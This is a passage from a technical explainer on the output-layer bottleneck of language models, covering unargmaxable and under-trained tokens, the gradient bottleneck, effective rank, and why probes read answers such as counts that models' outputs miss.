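Running the programme for a whole vocabulary would take too long, so a faster search handles most tokens. It starts with $h = w_t$ and finds the token $i$ that scores highest. It then reflects $h$ across the boundary on which $t$ and $i$ tie, which turns the deficit of $t$ into an equally large lead over $i$. If another token is now ahead, the search repeats the step, up to 2,500 times. It stops once $t$ scores highest, which proves that $t$ can rank first. If that never happens, $t$ might still be able to rank first, so it is checked with the programme, which gives an exact answer.

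For example, suppose the token's row is (1, 0), its two rivals' rows are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and there are no biases. At the starting point $h = (1, 0)$, the token scores 1 and both rivals score 2. Reflecting $h$ against the first rival gives $h = (0, -1)$, where the second rival is still ahead. Reflecting against the second gives $h = (-1, 0)$, where the token wins with −1 to the rivals' −2. The token's row is a corner of the hull, but the token wins only when $h$ points away from that row.

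Using both methods, Grivas and colleagues found unargmaxable tokens in 13 of 150 models. All 13 were translation models from the Helsinki NLP group, with d = 512 and a bias. They found none in the other 19 Helsinki models, the 111 translation models from other groups, or the seven language models. For the language models, the fast search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token. Of these seven, only GPT-2 writes text from left to right. The rest were versions of BERT and related models, which fill in blanks.

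Each of the 13 models had between 1 and 184 unargmaxable tokens. Most were single characters or strings of garbled Unicode. The only two recognisable word stems were a capitalised Russian word for "preliminary" and "erecti", which mostly came from misspelled or rare medical terms. The counts leave out tokens with digits or punctuation, which Grivas and colleagues did not check in the Helsinki models.

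It is unclear why only the Helsinki models had unargmaxable tokens. A bias and a single matrix shared by the input and output layers can't be enough to cause them, because 25 models from another project had both features but no such tokens. Chance in training seems to play some part. In one Chinese–English system, three networks that differed only in their random starting weights had 8, 3 and 366 tokens that the fast search couldn't classify, though the exact test showed that all of them could rank first.

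Language models predict text better when they can also look up similar contexts from their own training data. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) tested whether the lookup helps by letting unargmaxable words rank first. They used the same code to check two transformers trained on Wikipedia text and found no unargmaxable words in either.

Nobody appears to have published an exact check for unargmaxable tokens in a large language model from 2024 to 2026. Llama 3.1 405B has about 8 tokens per dimension, while GPT-2 had about 65 and no unargmaxable tokens, which gives some reason to expect few in recent models. But the ratio is only a rough guide, because the Helsinki models had unargmaxable tokens despite having far more dimensions than random weights would need to avoid them.

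Outsiders could run the test on some closed models. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) points out that the test requires only the set of logit vectors a model can produce, which users can work out from enough of its outputs. That set determines $W$ up to an invertible linear transformation, which doesn't change which points are inside the hull and which are at its corners.

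### What normalisation of the hidden state changes

So far, $h$ could have any length, but in modern models a normalisation step fixes its scale. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, describe the usual version, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. The result $\hat{x}$ has a length of $\sqrt{d}$ and the same direction as before. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number in $\gamma$ and may add a learned vector $\beta$, so a token's logit is

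$$\ell_v = w_v \cdot (\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) = (\gamma \odot w_v)\cdot \hat{x} + w_v \cdot \beta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

Without $\beta$ or any other bias, doubling $h$ doubles every logit and leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the direction of $h$ determines which token ranks first. After normalisation, $\hat{x}$ can still point in any direction. Normalisation therefore doesn't change which tokens are unargmaxable, as long as $\gamma$ has no zeros.

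With $\beta$, each token gets a fixed extra score $w_v \cdot \beta$, which works like a bias, so the length of $\hat{x}$ matters. In the triangle example with a bias of 0.5, "Darwin" could rank first only if $h$ were shorter than 1, but a normalised state with d = 2 has a length of 1.41. "Darwin" would pass the test of Grivas and colleagues but never rank first in the model, because their test allows every $h$ in the box, including many that normalisation can't produce.

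A fixed length also caps the probability of tokens that can win. When the row for "Darwin" was (−1, 0), the best direction for it was $h = (-L, 0)$, which gives

$$P(\text{Darwin}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-L/2} + e^{-2L}}$$

For $L$ = 1.41 this is 49%, and for $L$ = 10 it is 99%. Greedy decoding would pick "Darwin" in both cases, but sampling at the shorter length would miss it about half the time. In a model with d = 4,096, $\hat{x}$ has length 64. With the random rows of length one from the previous section, a length of about 16.4 was enough for 99%, so the cap should rarely matter for a token whose row is well separated from the rest. It matters more for a token that wins only narrowly, in a small range of directions.

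The network may also have difficulty producing hidden states that fall within a small range. Grivas and colleagues suspect that if a search algorithm rarely finds a hidden state that ranks a token first, training may rarely produce one too. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) applies a similar idea to longer texts. It divides a bounded space of hidden states into regions according to the next n tokens the model would most likely write. The regions shrink exponentially as n grows and eventually become too small for a transformer to reach.

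### Tokens that training neglected

Some tokens almost never appear in a model's output even though they may be able to rank first. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model and on different text, so the vocabulary can contain strings that rarely or never appear in the model's training data. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which made several models behave strangely when users asked them to repeat it.

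Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for these under-trained tokens in a wide range of open models. They used each model's weights to pick out suspicious tokens, then wrote repetitive prompts that would make any normal token a very likely continuation. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on all the prompts. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary met this criterion. In Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, they tested 2,540 and found 556 under-trained.

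They explain the low scores by how training adjusts the rows. Each training step moves the rows of the tokens that did not come next away from the current hidden state. If a token never comes next, its row moves only in this way, so the rows of such tokens drift in a shared direction, away from the average hidden state. The model can then give all of these tokens very negative logits at once. But a row that has moved far from the others may well be a corner of the hull. Its token would rank first if $h$ pointed in that unusual direction, but the network was never trained to produce such an $h$.

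An under-trained token is not necessarily unargmaxable. Land and Bartolo confirmed 49 under-trained tokens in GPT-2 Medium, while Grivas and colleagues found no unargmaxable tokens in the GPT-2 model they checked. The number of under-trained tokens also varies between models with the same vocabulary, with 3,161 in Gemma 2B and 800 in Gemma 7B.

Two forum posts tried to show that the strange tokens are unargmaxable. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* took the token vectors of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and recorded which token scored highest in each of three million random directions. Of 50,257 tokens, 510 never ranked first, including 85 of 133 known strange tokens. When the author replaced the vectors with random ones, every token ranked first at least 16 times.

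The post presents this as only suggestive, since a token at a corner could still lose all three million random draws if it wins in only a narrow range of directions. Its results support that caution. The tokens that never won include 72 of the first 93 in the vocabulary, which are the digits, letters and punctuation marks on an ordinary keyboard, and language models write many of these constantly. The calculation also ignores GPT-J's bias and wrongly assumes that the model uses the same matrix for input and output.

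*A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens* applied a linear programme to GPT-2 and reported that some tokens could never rank first. A notice at the top now warns that a bug in the code changes the conclusions and that there are probably fewer such tokens than the post claims. The post also calls some tokens "hard to speak". Like the (1, 0) token in the reflection example, they can rank first only when $h$ points somewhere other than along their own row. For a token the model was never trained to output, that may be almost as bad as being unargmaxable.

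### If an answer needed such a token

If "Darwin" were unargmaxable, greedy decoding could never write that token, even if a probe could read the right answer from the hidden state with perfect accuracy. Sampling could still produce it, because a token that never ranks first need not have a low probability. In the triangle example, its probability could be as high as 25%. Beam search could also produce it, by keeping "Darwin" as a runner-up until later tokens made the answer containing it the most probable.

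Greedy decoding might also produce the same word with other tokens. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, so the "Darwin" in "Charles Darwin" may have a different row from the "Darwin" that starts a line. The model could also spell the name with smaller tokens. Grivas and colleagues expected the unargmaxable tokens they found to do little harm to translations because the models had such alternatives, some of which would correct a spelling mistake. They were more worried that a model might never be able to produce words that refer to under-represented groups, though they found no case of this.

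Rare names are the factual answers most likely to be affected, and a single run of the linear programme can check a suspect token. Common tokens don't need this check. If a model has ever ranked "Charles" first in any context, then "Charles" is not unargmaxable, and a wrong answer about Darwin must have another cause.

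## Does training teach the output layer to read what the hidden states hold?

For nearly every token, some hidden state gives it the highest score, but training may fail to produce that hidden state or a $W$ that reads it correctly. Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, using an error signal that passes through $W$ before reaching the earlier layers. If $W$ distorts the signal, those layers may learn slowly or badly. $W$ could also learn more slowly than the layers whose output it reads.

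### How the error signal passes through W

During training, the model predicts the next token of an existing text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Let $p$ be the list of V predicted probabilities, and let $y$ be 1 for the actual token and 0 for all others. The slope of the loss with respect to the logits is

$$e = p - y$$

This error signal has V numbers. The layers before $W$ receive only its product with the transposed matrix, which has d:

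$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial h} = W^\top e$$

In the toy model with $h = (2, 1)$, "Charles", "Alfred" and "The" had probabilities of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. If the text continues with "Charles", then $e = (-0.45, 0.33, 0.12)$. The steepest way to reduce the loss would be to raise the logit of "Charles" by 0.45 and lower the other two by 0.33 and 0.12. But $W^\top e$ is (−0.166, −0.017), so a training step of size one moves $h$ by (0.166, 0.017), which raises all three logits, by 0.17, 0.10 and 0.15. The logit of "Charles" rises most, so "Charles" becomes more probable, but its lead over "Alfred" grows by 0.07 instead of 0.78.

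This happens because the logit of "The" in this model is always twice the margin between "Charles" and "Alfred". Any change to $h$ that widens the margin therefore also raises the logit of "The". We can split $e$ into a part that changes to $h$ can match and a perpendicular part that they can't. The perpendicular part is 98% as long as $e$.

Godey and Artzi found that, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, the part of the error signal that $W$ removed had 95% to 99% of the full signal's norm (its length). They call this the gradient bottleneck.

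They also prove that it persists over many contexts. Under mild conditions, the matrix of errors for all contexts has rank close to V. A training step changes the logits through $h$ and $W$, and each contributes a change of rank at most d. To first order, the total change has rank at most 2d, so it can't match the full error. The mixture of softmaxes doesn't avoid this, because the signal reaching the hidden state still has only d numbers.

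### Is the lost signal useful?

A loss of 95% to 99% leaves a part that is 14% to 31% as long as the original, rather than 1% to 5%, because the lost and surviving parts are at right angles and their lengths follow Pythagoras's theorem. In the toy model, the surviving part is 19% as long as the original.

A random $W$ would remove about this much too, because a random d-dimensional subspace keeps, on average, a share d/V of a vector's squared length. With d = 4,096 and V = 128,000, the removed part would have about 98% of the vector's norm. *Copy-Paste Language Models*, a later paper by the same two researchers, confirms that trained output layers lose about as much as random matrices of the same shape. The percentage therefore mostly reflects the ratio of d to V and is weak evidence of how well a particular model learned.

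A more basic objection is that $W^\top e$ is the exact gradient of the loss with respect to $h$. The part of $e$ that $W$ removes describes changes to the logits that no change to $h could make, so the earlier layers could not have used it with $W$ fixed. $W$ receives the whole error signal, since a training step moves each row $w_v$ by an amount proportional to $-e_v h$. In the toy model, this moves the three logits in exactly the ideal direction. The difficulty is that every other context uses the same rows.

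Still, trained output matrices preserve less of the error signal than they could. In Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 directions capture 70% of the signal over a batch of text, and a matrix aligned with those directions would preserve much more of it. In Llama 3.1 70B, projection kept the sign of the component for the actual next token, but it sharply shrank the largest components and made the many small ones for improbable tokens noisier.

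Godey and Artzi traced this effect in GPT-2 models using the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." The strongest component of the signal always belonged to the correct token, but the signal for "1907" also favoured nearby years, the one for "Wayne" favoured "Rooney" and "Bruce", and the one for "May" favoured "Might" and "Must". Some of this sharing might help a model generalise, but a signal that also favours 1906 is a poor way to teach it an exact date.

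### Slower learning with a narrower layer

To test whether the bottleneck slows training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about two billion parameters on 11 billion tokens each. Every model had six transformer layers, with d = 4,096 and V = 49,152. They built $W$ as the product of two thinner matrices to cap its rank, and the cap doubled from 32 to 4,096 across the eight models. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth as many as the rank-32 model took.

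Most of the improvement came between ranks 32 and 256, where the weighted average score on a set of standard benchmarks rose from 41.4 to 47.2. It reached 49.4 at rank 4,096, with the last doubling of the rank adding 0.55 points. Capping the rank also limits the distributions that $W$ can express, so we can't tell from these runs how much of the difference comes from the error signal.

A second experiment removes that ambiguity with an artificial language. Each sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated 64 times, so after the first symbol the model only has to copy. A narrow output layer can express this, because two dimensions are enough to rank any token first. Godey and Artzi trained models with d = 576 on 41 million tokens of the language, with vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. The language was harder to learn with larger vocabularies, and at the top of the range none of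 the learning rates they tried worked. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. The model with 16,384 symbols repeated a given symbol correctly, while the one with 131,072 mostly wrote other symbols.

But the amount of training per symbol also fell as the vocabulary grew. Godey and Artzi point out that even in the largest vocabulary each symbol occurred about 300 times. However, those occurrences came from only about five of the 640,000 training sequences, compared with 625 for each symbol in the smallest vocabulary. Having so few examples could explain part of the failure. The experiment shows that a model can fail to learn something its output layer can express, but it leaves open whether the model could learn the language with more data.

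### New output layers

If the narrow path through $W$ slows learning, a second path should help. *Copy-Paste Language Models* adds one that lets the model copy a token from earlier in the text. The current hidden state is compared with those at earlier positions, giving each position $\tau$ a weight $\alpha_\tau$. The weights sum to one, and the final probability of a token $v$ is

$$P(v) = (1-\lambda)\,P_W(v) + \lambda \sum_{\tau:\, x_\tau = v} \alpha_\tau$$

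where $P_W$ is the ordinary softmax output, $x_\tau$ is the token at position $\tau$, and the model chooses $\lambda$ for each context. A text usually has far fewer positions than the vocabulary has tokens, so this path loses less of the error signal. Early in a text it keeps up to 85% of the norm.

The extra path lowered perplexity from 16.33 to 15.83 in models of 135 million parameters, averaged over three training runs. At 1.7 billion parameters, it raised the average benchmark score from 62.5 to 63.1, and the model with the extra path reached the ordinary model's final loss with 80% of the training. That model also predicted tokens better when $\lambda$ was close to zero, which suggests that its earlier layers had learned more.

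Two further experiments tested whether the error signal was responsible. *Copy-Paste Language Models* blocked the signal from the copying path to the earlier layers, and the improvement in loss shrank from 0.031 to 0.008 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and a drop of one nat makes the actual next token about 2.7 times as probable.) In models that read and write single bytes, where V is 257 and d is 576, copying brought no gain.

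The gradient bottleneck predicts both results, but both could have other explanations. Any new component would probably work worse if the layers below it couldn't adapt to it, and copying a single byte may be less useful than copying a whole word. The copying model learned the repeated-symbol language at every vocabulary size up to 512,000, the size at which an ordinary model reached 34% accuracy. But it can point to an earlier position, so it doesn't need to learn each symbol separately.

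Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras (2026), in *MultiHashFormer*, replaced each token's single row with a unique code of four numbers, each ranging up to about 16,000. Four hash functions assign these numbers in a fixed but random-looking way. The output layer predicts the four numbers one after another, multiplies their probabilities, and rescales the products so that they sum to one over real tokens. By their derivation, this raises the upper bound on the rank from d to as much as 4d.

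On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Xue and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model scored 37.3%, against 28.6% for a standard model of that size. That gap probably overstates the new design's advantage, because the standard model scored higher, 30.4%, with only one billion parameters. The new design scored 35.3% at one billion. At 100 million it brought no consistent gain, and adding four ordinary layers to a standard model helped more on most tasks. Xue and colleagues trained each model only once. They attribute the gains to the higher rank, but the design also changes how the model represents its input, so the cause is uncertain.

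Neither paper's main experiments measure a probe-generation gap. They report perplexities and benchmark scores, which can improve because the hidden states contain more, because the output layer reads them better, or both. The copying path is also of limited use for facts that a model has to recall, since it can supply "Darwin" only if the name is already in the text.

### Does a collapsed matrix explain poor performance?

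Training could also leave $W$ with much less useful variety than its d columns allow. Researchers measure this with the effective rank. They compute the matrix's singular values $\sigma_k$, which give its strength along d perpendicular directions, and convert them into shares that sum to one:

$$R(W) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

If four singular values are equal, the effective rank is 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of their sum and the others 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, although the ordinary rank is still 4.

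Researchers became interested in this measure while trying to explain why small Pythia models, those with up to 160 million parameters, got worse towards the end of training, a problem known as saturation. In 2024, Godey, Villemonte de la Clergerie and Sagot linked saturation to the softmax bottleneck and a low effective rank of $W$.

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, tested the link between effective rank and performance by training 108 models similar to OLMo, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the token matrices. The best models usually had a high effective rank, but models with nearly the same loss could have very different ones. Among those with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, effective rank varied from 40% to 80% of the maximum. It depended strongly on training settings. Larger batches of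 text per step consistently raised it without reliably improving the model, and weaker weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, lowered it.

Kulkarni and colleagues also trained a 14-million-parameter model that matched Pythia-14M except in the arrangement of its attention layers. Pythia-14M's loss rose late in training as its effective rank fell sharply, but the new model showed neither change. They then trained a second version of the new model on less text and with smaller batches. Its effective rank fell well below the first version's, but its loss still didn't rise. A low effective rank is therefore not enough to cause saturation, at least in models this small.

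Effective rank is also a weak measure for studying lost answers because it describes only $W$, not the hidden states. A matrix can have a high effective rank and still be insensitive to the direction that separates two particular answers.

### Reading old hidden states with a newer matrix

He and colleagues examined $W$ and the hidden states together. They took a hidden state from training step $t$, kept it fixed, and decoded it with the matrix from another step $s$. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the margin is then

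$$m^{(t,s)} = h^{(t)} \cdot \big(w^{(s)}_{\text{are}} - w^{(s)}_{\text{is}}\big)$$

If an output matrix $W$ from later in training gives the right answer where the model's own $W$ fails, the hidden state already contained the information needed. Linear probes were also trained on the same states.

Early in training, the probes were much more accurate than $W$. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512 of 143,000, a probe correctly classified the subject as singular or plural in 93% of such prompts. The model's own $W$ gave the right verb the higher score in 50%, the same as chance. By step 2,000 both were at 100%.

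An undertrained $W$ can't be the whole explanation, though. He and colleagues also decoded the step-512 states with the matrices from other intermediate checkpoints, and the best scored 49%. The hidden states encoded whether the subject was singular or plural in a direction that none of these matrices used to predict the verb, so the hidden states also had to change for the model to answer correctly.

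Swapping did help with ordinary next-token prediction, but mainly in languages other than English. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, using the step-1,000 matrix with Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states lowered the loss by 1.50 nats. Only 2.3% of that text was English, although Pythia learned mostly from English. On the English part, the best matrix lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats, and the step-1,000 matrix raised it by 0.73.

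Across 320 prompts like the "keys to the cabinet" example, the same swap to the final matrix raised the accuracy of Pythia-1B's step-1,000 states from 80.0% to 92.5%. When He and colleagues rotated the final matrix before the swap to align it as closely as possible with the step-1,000 matrix, accuracy fell to 56.6%. A rotation doesn't change the lengths of the rows or the angles between them, so the gain depends on how the whole matrix is oriented relative to the hidden states, not on a better arrangement of the rows among themselves.

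In Pythia, the rows of $W$ changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. He et al. located this period by tracking groups of rows that moved together. The rows began to reflect meaning at about the same time. By step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, probes could pick out all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest changes came 1% to 3% of the way through the main training phase, but the peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

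### What happens when W learns faster?

These comparisons don't show whether the learning rate of $W$ affects the gap. He and colleagues therefore trained models of 31 million parameters with the same starting weights and the same text in the same order, varying only this rate. They set it to a quarter of its usual value, its usual value, or four times that value. The probe predicted which of four frequency classes the next token would belong to, and they compared its predictions with the model's own.

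The early gap was smaller when $W$ had a higher learning rate. It closed by step 1,024 at the two higher rates and by step 2,048 at the lowest. At the lowest rate, decoding step-256 hidden states with the matrix from step 512 instead of the one from step 256 lowered the loss by 0.91 nats. At the highest rate, hidden states from each step were decoded best by the matrix from the same step.

After 0.27 billion tokens, the model with the fastest $W$ had a loss 1.20 nats below the one trained at the usual rate, but by the end of training, after 10 billion tokens, all the losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. A slow $W$ can therefore delay the use of information in the hidden states without doing much lasting harm to prediction. He et al. ran each setting only once. $W$ also held 42% of the parameters in these models, against about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in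 larger models.

### The gaps that remain

Some gaps remained at the end of Pythia's training. The table shows how often a probe and the model's own $W$ chose correctly between two answers in Pythia-6.9B, along with the probe's accuracy before training.

| Task | Probe before training | Probe at the end | Model's own W at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet (are/is) | 60% | 100% | 100% |
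| The author that the senators admire (likes/like) | 73% | 100% | 91% |
| The author that admires the senators (likes/like) | 73% | 100% | 75% |
| Which is greater, 64 or 84? | 86% | 100% | 63% |
| Which is smaller, 64 or 84? | 86% | 100% | 45% |

The number comparisons have the largest gaps but are the weakest evidence. A probe can learn a value for each number from its token alone, which is why it did so well on an untrained model. The probe may be doing the comparison itself, in which case the hidden state need not contain the answer.

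The sentences about the author give stronger evidence, especially in Pythia-1B. The probe's accuracy on "The author that admires the senators" rose from 56%, close to guessing, to 100% over training, while the model's own $W$ reached only 79%. Training had put whether the subject was singular or plural into the final hidden state, but the output layer often failed to use it.

Replacing $W$ with one from another checkpoint barely helped. In Pythia-6.9B, the best alternative raised accuracy on these sentences from 75% to 79%. The rows of $W$ for the verbs can't be the only cause of the errors either, because the two kinds of sentence about the author use the same verb pairs, and the same $W$ did much better on one kind than on the other. The difference must come from how the hidden states represent the subject's number in each kind.

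This is still not a probe-generation gap, because the test compares only two tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the correct verb was never the most probable token after prompts such as "The author that admires the senators", even when it was more probable than the wrong verb, so greedy decoding would never have produced it.

For simple facts, He and colleagues found no such difficulty. On 26 prompts like "The capital of France is", the fully trained Pythia-6.9B always ranked the right capital above the wrong one, and ranked it first in the whole vocabulary on 96% of the prompts. These facts are among the best known, so the result doesn't show what happens with answers a model has rarely seen.

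## Can an answer be stored in a direction that its own tokens do not read?

Even after training, Pythia-6.9B sometimes chose the wrong verb for "The author that admires the senators", although its final hidden state encoded that the subject was singular. One possible explanation is that the model stores this fact in a direction nearly orthogonal to the unembedding rows for the answer tokens. Several papers from 2026 give the same explanation for counting errors, a much-studied failure.

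### What a pair of rows can detect

As in the toy model, a fact can affect the choice between two tokens only if it moves the hidden state along the difference between their rows. If the movement lines up with the right answer's row but equally with the competitor's, both logits rise by the same amount and the margin stays the same.

Most directions in the hidden state make no difference to the choice among any small set of answers. For example, the choice among the digits 1 to 9 depends on eight differences between their rows in the unembedding matrix. If the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, it can move in at least 4,088 independent directions without affecting that choice.

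However, the full list of logits preserves everything in the hidden state if the columns of $W$ are linearly independent. A fact can then leave the logits of particular tokens unchanged, but not those of the whole vocabulary. The only possible exception is a single direction that raises all the logits equally, because the softmax cancels its effect.

Digit rows could in principle read a number from a single direction. Suppose the model stores a count $c$ as a length $\alpha c$ along a direction $u$ of length one, the row for digit $k$ has a component $\beta k$ along $u$, and the rest of the hidden state lowers that digit's logit by $\alpha\beta k^2/2$. Then

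$$\ell_k = \alpha\beta\left(kc - \frac{k^2}{2}\right) = \frac{\alpha\beta}{2}\left(c^2 - (k-c)^2\right)$$

which is highest when $k = c$. The correct digit leads its neighbours by $\alpha\beta/2$, so the rows must differ enough along $u$ for this to be a clear lead.

### Counting cats with the wrong digits

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) asked Qwen3-8B how many cats a passage mentioned, varying its length and the number of other animals. Linear probes predicted the count with an R² above 0.99, where 1 means perfect prediction. But when the model had to choose a digit from 1 to 9, it was right 13.7% of the time, little better than guessing.

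Garcia then measured the cosine between the probes' weights and the rows of $W$ for number tokens. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cosines had an average absolute value of 0.016 and were at most 0.032 at every layer. Garcia concluded that the model has the count but stores it where it can't affect the digit tokens' scores.

Two repairs tested this diagnosis. The first retrained only the nine digit rows of $W$, which contain 36,864 numbers. The second left $W$ unchanged and trained 7.67 million numbers to change attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier positions. It used LoRA, a method that trains small additions to existing weight matrices.

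| Method | Only digits allowed | Any next token allowed | Free greedy generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Digit rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention changed | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |
| Probe's prediction, rounded | 98.7% | not tested | 96.0% |

The 60.3% comes from rows trained specifically to outscore non-digit tokens. The 83.1% is an average over five training runs on a mixture of counting objects, counting letters and addition. On counting objects alone, three runs reached 94.5% to 97.0%.

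When the output was limited to digits, retraining the rows also raised accuracy from 49.3% to 98.0% on counting letters and from 57.7% to 99.2% on giving the length of a list.

Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, reached the same diagnosis by following the count through the network. They found that it remained linearly decodable through the final layer, but that the digit tokens' vectors in $W$ were orthogonal to the direction encoding it. They then used their probes to guide a LoRA correction to $W$ that changed about 0.001% of the parameters. Across six models, the correction improved single-digit counting by at most 80% while preserving general abilities.

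### Most directions are nearly at right angles

A cosine of 0.016 is about what chance would produce, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles. In Garcia's comparison, random directions averaged 0.013, and a permutation test found no difference between them and the count probes. The digit rows therefore show no special alignment with the probes, but nothing suggests that the model stored the count in an unusually inaccessible direction.

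Garcia replies that features the model does express are better aligned. A probe for the token that the model was about to write had a cosine of 0.115 with the relevant rows, against 0.035 for the count probe in the same comparison. The small cosines would also be an obstacle if the count moved the hidden state along the probe's direction. The digit rows have an average length of 1.455, so with cosines between −0.032 and 0.032, $\beta$ can be at most about 0.012. For the correct digit to lead by one, each extra cat would have to move the hidden state by about 170, but the whole normalised state has a length of only 64 before the model's learned rescaling.

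But a probe's weights need not point in the direction the hidden state moves as the count changes, because regression also chooses weights to cancel out unrelated variation, such as differences between passages. The difference between the average hidden states for different counts is a better guide to that movement. In layers 31 to 35, this difference had a cosine of 0.038 with the number rows. Garcia groups this value with those near chance, although it is about three times the random average.

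The cosine also poorly predicts whether the model can answer. On questions in more natural language, such as how many dogs someone saw in a park, Qwen3-8B gave the right number in 88.7% of short replies, yet the average cosine was only 0.015. Fine-tuning the digit rows on counting examples raised accuracy from 24.5% to 51.5%, but the cosine rose only from 0.007 to 0.028, which is still within the range that the paper treats as orthogonal.

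Garcia reports worse misalignment in the larger Qwen3-14B, but gives two different average cosines for it, 0.011 and 0.006. The first matches the average for random directions in that model's 5,120 dimensions, and only the second is clearly below chance.

Training may do little to align digit rows with counts, since digits in ordinary text often belong to dates or numbered lists. Consistent with this, fine-tuning the digit rows for 3,000 steps on sums such as "3+4=7" left the cosine near 0.01 and lowered counting accuracy to 18.0%.

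### Probes often read a state that W never sees

Garcia computes the main cosines from hidden states averaged over the animal words in the passage, and the model never applies $W$ to that average. The rounded predictions in the table use the last position, but from an early layer, the second or third of 36.

Later layers can still convert a count from an early layer into a form that $W$ reads. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced one such case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku text wrapped to a fixed line width, so it had to predict where each line would end. After the first layer, a linear probe recovered the number of characters in the current line with an R² of 0.985.

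The average states for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured most of it. Attention heads rotated this curve to compare the current position with the line width, and later steps combined the result with the length of the next word. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count in the early layers with a different one, the predicted line breaks changed, so the model was using the count to predict them.

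Qwen3-8B's final layer held the count less precisely than the early layers. A probe on the final layer had an R² of 0.974. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 9, that implies a typical error of 0.42, so rounding would give the right number only about 77% of the time if the errors follow a normal distribution. Changing attention raised the R² to 0.998 and reduced the typical error to about 0.12, so part of the improvement may have come from a more precise count in the hidden state.

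In another of Garcia's tests, a classifier with separate weights for each digit reached 100% accuracy on final-layer states. These states may therefore still contain the exact count, in a form that a single direction captures poorly.

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to count the words in lists of 3 to 15 common words. They checked how often a linear probe on the last layer, at the answer position, recovered the true count when the model got it wrong. Probes trained on shuffled answers were right about 7% of the time. Five of the seven models are shown here.

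| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.5% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.4% | 85.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 39.2% | 90.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 30.2% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.5% | 96.4% |

These numbers are much stronger evidence that the answer reaches the final layer, but the probe and $W$ still aren't always applied to the same hidden state. Qwen and Gemma write "11" as two tokens, so they choose between 11 and 12 after the first "1", using a new hidden state. In Qwen2.5-32B, 69% of the cases where the probe was right and the model wrong involved lists of 11, 13 or 15 words. Llama has a single token for each of these numbers, so its result is easier to interpret. About 99% of its errors on these lists were counts that were too low, so its logits may rank the counts sensibly but with a consistent bias.

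The probe may also have used the length of the prompt. Common words are mostly single tokens, so each extra list item made the prompt one token longer. A hidden state that recorded only its position in the text could reveal the count. When Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 words and tested it on lists of 11 to 15, its predictions stayed near 10 and it got none right, which shows that it hadn't found a general number line.

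### Late layers that favour another answer

A small margin can also have a different cause: the answer token's row responds to the correct information, but another part of the network adds stronger support for a competitor. Each layer adds a vector to the hidden state, so with the final rescaling held fixed, the margin is a sum of the layers' contributions:

$$\ell_a - \ell_b = \sum_j \Delta_j \cdot (w_a - w_b)$$

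Here $\Delta_j$ is what component $j$ adds, after rescaling. A negative term identifies a component that pushes the output towards the wrong answer.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* applies a similar measure to questions about how many times a letter occurs in a word, where the answer is one, two or three. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, and Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1". The correct count was present in earlier layers, but the last two layers' feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, lowered its probability. In some models, the final layer's attention also lowered it.

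In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked models to count ten repetitions of "apple". Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8, even though a probe on the last position predicted the count with an R² above 0.99 in nearly every layer. At layer 14 of 16, the logit lens ranked 12 highest among the numbers before the feed-forward block and 8 highest after it. Here too, the probe may have tracked prompt length instead of the count, because the 13 lists used for it differed only in how many times the word appeared.

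With that block's output removed, the model still answered 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words, and answered 16 for lists of 12 and 15. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the output of a late block with its average on another task gave correct answers for 8, 9 and 11 words, but gave 11 for 10 words and 13 for 12. The late block contributed to the errors, but it wasn't simply masking a correct answer that $W$ would otherwise have produced.

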